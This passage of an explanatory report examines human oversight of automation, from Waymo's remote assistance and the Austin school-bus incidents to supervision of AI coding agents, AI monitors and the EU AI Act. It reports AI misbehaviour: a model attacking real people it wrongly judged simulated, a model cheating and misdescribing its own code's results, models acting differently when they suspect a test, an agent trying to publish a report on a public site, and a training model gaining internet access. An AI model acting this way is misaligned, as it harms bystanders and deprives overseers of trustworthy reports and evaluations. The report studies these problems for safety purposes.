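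Markey's office also objects that half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and gives the most complex cases to a team based in the US. Familiarity with American roads could well help an agent interpret an unusual scene. But no reply or investigation so far gives an error rate for either group, so the size of the risk is unknown.

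### When the advice is wrong

The best-documented mistake came from a remote assistance agent in Michigan. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then prompted the agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

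Markey's office suggests that the agent might have lacked a US licence or received outdated images. The agent's location makes a missing licence less likely, and images delayed by a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered because the bus was stationary. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The report argues more convincingly that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. A car's ability to reject advice protects best against errors it can recognise by itself, such as a path that would hit a cyclist its sensors can detect. But in this incident, the car asked about the bus because it needed help interpreting the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

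Waymo's designers therefore have to calibrate the software's reliance on people by deciding how much weight it should give to a person's answer. For a school bus, wrongly driving on is far more harmful than waiting, so the software could require a second opinion before the car moves.

Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, and human error was not the main problem. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year before Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025. The recall updated the software in 3,067 vehicles, but another incident followed in January 2026.

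In a crash, remote staff can usually help only afterwards. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a student in Santa Monica, California, the car braked on its own. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries.

### When the car does not ask

This kind of remote assistance is useless if the software fails to detect when it needs help. Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with closed lanes. In May 2026 the company paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars handled roadworks. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

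The problem came back that autumn. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

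Later that month Waymo issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is partly social. A human driver who has never seen police cars weave across a freeway to hold back traffic will usually slow down and stay behind them, though no road sign covers the situation.

A safety operator might have caught these errors by braking at the cones. A remote agent who only answers requests could not have done so unless the car had requested help. Remote staff could instead watch the cars continuously, but with one agent for every 43 cars, they could give each car little attention. Like any other monitor, they would also face long waits for rare failures.

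### Taking the safety driver out

Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo now operates in 15 US cities. Tesla's service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started to offer some rides with no employee on board. Tesla told Markey that the service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, so it applied that phrase even to rides with an employee in the car.

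A car's record with a monitor on board does not show how the car would do without one, because the monitor may have prevented some crashes. Nuro told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents, slightly more than the 1.6 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for reported crashes. But Nuro's figure excludes crashes that were someone else's fault, and in its letter Nuro did not separate miles with a person on board from miles without one.

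Waymo has the largest driverless record. It told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. In a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found 85% fewer such crashes over 56.7 million miles. The independent IIHS study found a smaller reduction of 68%, but it counted different crashes, so it does not contradict Waymo's figures.

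All of these figures support the view that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they operate, but they leave out problems that don't involve a crash. The school-bus incident in January and the two freeway incidents caused no collision, so they don't count towards a crash rate. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A car that blocks a fire engine may cause serious harm that is not recorded in its crash data.

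### Does a sleeping passenger need calibrated trust?

Late one night in 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home. He woke when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes his case as one of many.

Sleeping at the wheel of a Level 2 car would be extreme misuse, but a passenger can sleep in a driverless taxi without affecting the driving, because they have no part in it. Passengers' trust therefore doesn't need the resolution and specificity that a supervisor's does. If they fail to notice that the car handles junctions better than roadworks, the ride is no less safe.

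Passengers' trust still affects whether they get into a driverless car. Someone who distrusts a safe robotaxi and drives home tired may be worse off, and so may someone who trusts an unsafe one. To choose well, passengers only have to know which option is safer. They can learn almost nothing about rare crashes from their own rides, so they have to rely on published data or a regulator's decision to allow the service.

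The firefighters' visit also shows that without a driver, nobody in the car is responsible for checking on a passenger who doesn't respond. A taxi driver can usually tell whether a passenger is asleep or unconscious, and can shake them awake. A remote agent may have to call for help. Most riders who don't answer are presumably just asleep, so most of these calls will be false alarms, and an operator's reasonable caution can burden an ambulance service.

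Most of the need for calibrated trust therefore moves to the operating company and the regulator. The company decides which roads its cars may use, how many agents to employ and how far the software should follow their advice. The regulator has to decide whether to believe the company. In California, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways. Regulators can restrict a car's use by type of road, so their trust can be more specific than a passenger's, but they depend on companies for much of the data. Other road users have even less say. A construction worker on Highway 101 never chose to rely on a robotaxi, but has to trust that someone else has checked that it can drive safely through the work zone.

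## How do people supervise AI agents that work on their own?

An AI agent may do almost any kind of computer work, unlike a robotaxi, which only drives. The person who gives the agent a task usually has to supervise it too, whereas a robotaxi has company staff to help it. To merge two customer databases, for example, an agent might take about 200 separate actions as it reads files and writes, runs and corrects a program. The user can approve each action beforehand, watch and interrupt when something looks wrong, or check the merged database at the end.

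Approving each action corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale. It can stop a harmful command, such as one that deletes the original records, before it runs. It is worse at catching a mistake that runs through many steps, such as treating customers with the same name as one person, because each command may look sensible by itself. Approval is also slow. At 10 seconds each, 200 approvals take 33 minutes, and the user can't leave. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, could not start a large task and walk away under the original default settings. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once.

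Someone who watches the agent work has a better chance of noticing that it is matching customers by name. But a deletion can finish before anyone reacts, so interrupting often limits the damage rather than preventing it. Watching also takes sustained attention, which people struggle to maintain when errors are rare and they have other work.

Reviewing the finished work is the fastest way to supervise an agent if the result is easy to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that an agent that cheats on a task could mislead its user when success is hard to verify. A review also comes too late to prevent actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Without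 the check, the report could have been public by the time a person reviewed it, even if its contents had no errors.

### How do users supervise agents in practice?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. The most detailed data came from Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

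Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in the three months or so to early January 2026. Because it grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were also building up trust and setting more ambitious tasks. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

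The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%.

Anthropic's agent, like a Waymo car, asks for help only if it detects that it needs it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

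People were also less involved in harder work done by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Did users become better supervisors?

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but the same data would also fit a decline in supervision.

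Interruptions measure only the problems that users notice. Suppose new users set easy tasks, where 10 turns in 100 go wrong, and interrupt five of those 10. Experienced users set harder tasks, where 30 turns in 100 go wrong, and interrupt nine of those 30. Interruptions have risen from 5% to 9% of turns, as in the study, but the share of errors that users catch has fallen from 50% to 30%. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible reason for the rise, and did not measure how many errors users missed.

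Many interruptions had little to do with errors. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

The people who interrupted more may not have been the ones who approved automatically. Experienced users approved automatically in 40% of their sessions. If they still interrupted only 5% of turns in those sessions, they would have to interrupt about 12% of turns in their other sessions to average 9%, assuming sessions of both kinds had the same number of turns. The whole increase would then come from sessions in which users had not handed over approval.

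Experienced users may also have differed from the start. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study came out, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it before reaching that many. Manual approval was also the default, so part of the move away from it may just reflect people discovering the settings.

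Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore be a good sign, so the count alone doesn't measure how well people supervise an agent. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors and count how many the supervisors catch.

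### How many dangerous commands do people approve?

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

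Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped, calculated from the published totals.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
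| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people check each request less carefully as requests pile up, would produce such a drop. However, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would also have reached 50 sooner, so some of the drop may be because they made up more of the later group. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the start.

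Most doubts about the experiment concern how far its results apply elsewhere. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the automatic check in this experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command, safe or dangerous, would score 100%. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

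Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are presumably safe. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may do different work.

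The experiment compared an automatic check with people answering prompts. It did not include people who let an agent run and interrupted it, so it does not test Anthropic's February claim that experienced users supervise well by watching.

Human attention seems more useful for reviewing plans than for reviewing individual commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. Some rejections will be matters of taste, but people do seem to read the plans. A plan describes the whole job in terms the user understands, and there are far fewer plans than commands. In the database example, a user might well object to a plan that said "match customers by name".

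By June 2026, 62% of users had already at some point turned permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks an action in this mode, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Users therefore get fewer requests, and each is more likely to concern a real problem. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

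### What makes agents different from older automation?

The officers of the Royal Majesty used their GPS for one purpose, and it worked the same way for years. An AI agent, by contrast, may repair a program in the morning and summarise a contract in the afternoon, and doing one well is only weak evidence that it will do the other well. Users therefore need to judge how far to trust an agent for each function separately (high functional specificity), but they have little experience of each one. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks each working day, spread evenly over 50 kinds, sees each kind about once a week.

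Suppose the company also releases a new version every two months. Between releases, the user sees about eight examples of each kind of task. Even if all eight go well, the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates gives an upper limit of 31% on the failure rate. As with software updates to driverless cars, the user doesn't know how much of this experience applies to the new version.

Agents also explain themselves fluently, but a convincing explanation may be wrong. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly,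 it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a more everyday example from quick, tentative tests of a newer Anthropic model. The model seemed to cheat so rarely that peralice first suspected that the grading software was raising false alarms. In fact, the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. A user who read only the description would have missed it. Another reason for caution is that extra information can make people worse at spotting a system's mistakes, as in the experiments on explanations described earlier.

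The work may also be too fast or too long for anyone to follow. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on safety at the AI company OpenAI, mentions a mathematics project that used 10,000 agents. If each agent took one action a minute and a person needed 10 seconds to read each action, that person would need about 28 hours to read one minute of the agents' work. Bainbridge suggested that a computer should work at a speed its supervisor can follow, but slowing the agents that much would remove most of the reason for using so many.

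### Can tests tell people how far to trust an agent?

Since users learn slowly from their own experience, they might rely on tests by the developer or an outside body. But a test is good evidence only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

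A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result. In the worst case, it behaves differently whenever the possibility comes up. Out of 300 test runs without a failure, only the 12 in which it did not come up would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 22%.

There is some evidence that awareness of tests affects models' behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much,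 so readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the results.

peralice tried to measure the size of the effect in one task that tempted the model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor hardly changed, cheating in 57% and 53% of runs. If the same gap existed between tests and ordinary use, someone who relied on the test would expect about a fifth of the cheating they would really get. This was a single artificial task, though, and most tests don't announce themselves.

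A model might also do more harm in a test than in ordinary use. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often attacked people after concluding that they weren't real. But such a model would be safer in ordinary use only if it could recognise it, and in July Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated.

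Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety, warns that an evaluation could be weaker evidence if the model is aware of being tested. A clean result then justifies less trust than it seems to, and nobody can work out how much less without knowing how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Developers can avoid part of this problem by checking what agents do in ordinary use, because the work there is real even if the model wrongly suspects a test.

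### Why do companies use AI to monitor AI?

No company could employ enough people to read everything its agents do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection. The others are training models to behave as intended, limiting what they can reach, and blocking dangerous requests and actions.

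Monitoring can also have layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes automatic detectors, a model that reviews what agents do, and further AI investigators, with people responding at the end. An invented example shows why one layer is not enough. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless actions, which makes about 10,000 alerts. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 21 people working eight hours a day. Fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real, so approval fatigue would return, this time from reviewing alerts.

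Suppose a slower second monitor keeps eight of the nine real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. People then get about 108 alerts a day and can check them in under two hours. About one in 13 is real, so people have a much better reason to look carefully. However, they miss one more harmful action because the second monitor dismisses a real alert.

Detecting a problem helps only if someone or something acts on it. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the job until two and a half hours had passed.

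OpenAI now has a central system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This speeds up the halt but not the decision. A more useful change for the decision is a rule, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, that stops a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agent therefore stops, rather than continues, when a person is slow or undecided. Under that rule, the September job would have run for about 45 minutes after the problem began.

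OpenAI also built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room itself breaks down. This makes stopping the safe state, as it often is for a car. Stopping works well for a training run, which the company can usually restart later at some expense, but less well for an agent halfway through merging two databases, because it could leave customers' records in a mess. Designers of such tasks need a way to undo or complete the unfinished work.

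### How can people know how far to trust the monitor?

An automatic monitor is also automation, so people can trust it too much or too little. Their experience is a particularly poor guide to how well it works, because false alarms interrupt them while missed dangers usually go unnoticed. They may switch off a monitor that often blocks harmless commands, even if it is very good at catching dangerous ones. If a monitor never interrupts them, they can't tell whether there was nothing to catch or it missed every danger.

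Developers can learn more about a monitor by planting dangerous actions and counting how many it catches. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits real internal traffic. Apollo Research ran similar tests for Anthropic, using synthetic attacks on the auto mode classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier had not simply learned the examples.

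Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch. But some real failures will be of kinds no tester thought of, and the miss rate for those could be higher. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal. It doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

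A monitor also adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, just as the Royal Majesty's position alarm shared the GPS's error. If an agent and its monitor come from similar models, developers should measure how often the monitor catches that agent's errors, because its average score on other errors may overstate that rate.

Trust in a monitor also affects how much work people give the agent. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check let through 11%, about an eighth as many. The check's benefit would disappear if people who relied on it had their agents attempt eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands increased by the same proportion, far fewer would still get through than with human review.

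The harm from each missed command could grow, however, if users give their agents access to more valuable systems. Anthropic still recommends that a person review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment suggests that this will help only if reviews are rare and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to do more than click "approve". Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm, which limits the damage from a missed command even if people trust the monitor too much.

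## When should the human monitor be removed?

People often monitor machines badly, but that alone doesn't justify removing them as monitors, because whatever replaces them may be worse. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a test for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares their rates of missed failures and false alarms, weighted by the severity of each error and the probability of a failure.

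### The expected-value test

If correct decisions cost nothing, a monitor's expected cost per decision is:

- *p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Here *p* is the probability that there is a failure to detect. Suppose a person misses 30% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal cases, while a machine misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 2%. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000. With one failure in 1,000 decisions, the costs are:

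- person: 0.001 × 0.30 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.30
- machine: 0.001 × 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.07

The table adds two lower failure rates and the option of having no monitor at all.

| Probability of failure | Person | Machine | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.000076 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The machine is better when failures are fairly common, and the person is better when they are very rare. At the lowest rate, 100,000 decisions include one failure, and the machine raises about 2,000 false alarms. These cost twice as much as missing the failure would, so having no monitor would be better than having this one. The person and the machine break even when the machine's fewer misses exactly make up for its extra false alarms:

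- *p* × (0.30 − 0.05) × 1,000 = (1 − *p*) × (0.02 − 0.001)
- *p* ≈ 0.000076, or about one failure in 13,000 decisions

The person's advantage with rare failures comes almost entirely from the machine's settings. The two are about equally good at telling failures from normal cases (the sensitivity measure *d′* is 3.6 for the person and 3.7 for the machine), but the machine responds to weaker evidence. If its designers raised its threshold until only 0.1% of normal cases set it off, it would miss about 27% of failures, and its expected loss at the lowest failure rate would be 0.0037, slightly below the person's 0.0040. Designers should therefore adjust a machine to the expected failure rate before concluding that a person would do better.

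### What if people miss more when failures are rarer?

The table uses a 30% miss rate for the person at every failure rate, but people with other work to do may well miss a larger share as failures become rarer. If the person missed 90% at the lowest failure rate, their cost would be 0.010. That is half the cost of the machine with its original settings, but no better than having no monitor and nearly three times the cost of the adjusted machine.

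The machine is therefore the better choice over a wider range of failure rates when the person is less attentive. If the person misses 90% of failures, the break-even point for the original machine moves from one failure in 13,000 decisions to one in about 45,000. When failures are rarer than that, the machine's false alarms still outweigh the person's misses.

When failures are rarer, even a perfectly attentive monitor would sensibly miss a larger share of them. With these costs and one failure in 1,000 decisions, the monitor should respond to any reading that is more likely in a failure than in normal operation. With one failure in 100,000, the monitor should respond only if the reading is at least 100 times as likely in a failure as in normal operation.

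### Should people give up control to a better machine?

Some philosophers argue that people should give up control of a task once a machine is reliably better at it than they are. They cite evidence that people defer to machines that are usually right and that training does little to prevent this, so a human supervisor offers much less protection than they seem to. For high-stakes decisions, the philosophers would have people keep doing the task until the machine outperforms a skilled person, or split it up and automate only the parts where the machine already does. After that, complacency hardly matters, because someone who blindly follows the machine will do better than someone who decides alone. People should then not intervene in the machine's part of the work, since their corrections would tend to add errors.

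In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, divided its claims decisions between software and staff. It was handling about two million claims a year and accepting about 96% of them. The software could accept simple claims immediately but could not reject any, so staff handled every claim it did not accept. This removed people from the decisions where a mistake would do the least harm, since a wrong acceptance costs the insurer some money but a wrong rejection could leave an injured person without help.

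However, a person can still be useful when the machine is the better monitor. In the example with one failure in 1,000 decisions, the cost with the machine alone is 0.070. If an alarm from either the person or the machine triggers a response, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1.5% of failures and the cost falls by about half, to 0.036, not counting the person's wages.

That gain nearly disappears if the person and the machine tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check had let through. If the person in the example caught the same share of the machine's misses, the cost would be 0.068, and even a small wage would exceed the saving. Whether to remove a monitor should therefore depend on how many of the machine's misses the person catches, which may have little to do with how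 well the person does alone.

Conditions can also change after people have given up control. Suppose a machine makes one error in 1,000 ordinary cases but gets half of all unusual cases wrong, while people make one error in 200 ordinary cases and one in ten unusual ones. The machine makes fewer errors overall as long as unusual cases make up less than about 1% of cases. If their share rises to 2%, the machine makes about 11 errors per 1,000 cases and people would make about 7, though by then they may be out of practice. It helps to use the machine only in conditions where it has performed well, provided someone notices when those conditions no longer hold.

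Which monitor is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is, and people may disagree about that. At the lowest failure rate in the table, the machine with its original settings becomes the better monitor if a miss is more than about 7,600 times as bad as a false alarm. A machine that recommends a medical treatment has to weigh an unnecessary treatment against an untreated illness, and its weights may differ from the doctor's or the patient's. The problem is worse in court. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the risk scores US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial leave out some of the factors a judge must consider. Even if such a score predicted reoffending better than any judge, it would not be enough to decide who should be released.

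Finally, superiority is hard to prove. Showing that the failure rate is below the break-even point in the example would take about 39,500 decisions without a failure, and a failure-free record is weaker evidence if the software or the conditions change. The person's miss rate is also hard to measure, because at one failure in 100,000 decisions, a researcher would need about three million decisions to observe 30 failures. Planting failures is much quicker, but it makes them more common, so the person will probably be more alert than in normal work.

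### Accountability and public acceptance

An organisation may want to keep a human monitor even if the machine makes fewer errors. Someone who loses a benefit or goes to prison may reasonably want a human to explain the decision and reconsider it. Green cites studies in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and describes protesters carrying signs that read "Families over Algorithms". Accountability may also improve monitoring. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance were less likely to follow an automated aid uncritically.

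These benefits depend on the person having real influence over the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they could barely control. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

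One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but valves that staff had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the water. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators had to infer the water level from an indirect reading, wrongly concluded that there was too much water, and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

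A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but stated that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Newspapers mostly blamed the operators. The operators made the accident worse, and the outcome might have been better if the plant had stopped them from switching off the pumps. But designers had built the misleading control room, and managers had tolerated a recurring blockage in the pipes instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it.

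Certification can also shift blame onto the pilot. Elish explains that, under US rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

Elish studied a few famous accidents, so the article cannot show how often operators take unfair blame. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. But a monitor who is present and appears able to intervene is easy to blame. Soon after Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, although investigators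 later criticised both the company and its operator.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can help governments adopt algorithms they should not use. Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that people be free to override the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement, but none of these defined the term.

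According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. London police officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. Still, the promise of human oversight reassures the public and lets agencies blame their staff when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man on the basis of a clearly incorrect face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, but admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

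Green argues that before using an algorithm, a government agency should justify in writing why it needs one, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, but sees little reason to allow an algorithm with oversight if people would not trust it without oversight.

That last step is too strict, because an algorithm that is not good enough alone may be good enough with a person who can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, the person and the machine did better together than either alone. Green himself cites an evaluation in which staff at a US child-welfare agency overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But the demand for evidence is sound, because the pair would do no better than the machine if the person always followed the machine.

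### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as amended in July 2026, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor its operation
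- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law therefore seems to allow one person to supervise many systems and stop them if necessary. But it does not allow a company to remove human oversight from a high-risk system altogether, even if the company can prove that the system makes fewer errors than people.

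Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find the duty weak because providers, the companies that develop the systems, only have to make awareness of the bias possible. Yet automation bias also depends on the organisation that uses the system, which has a separate duty to appoint competent overseers. The rule is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Awareness may not help much either, since some students in the spacecraft simulation followed wrong advice despite a warning.

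Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the law to refer to current research on human behaviour. Delays in preparing those standards are one reason the oversight rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

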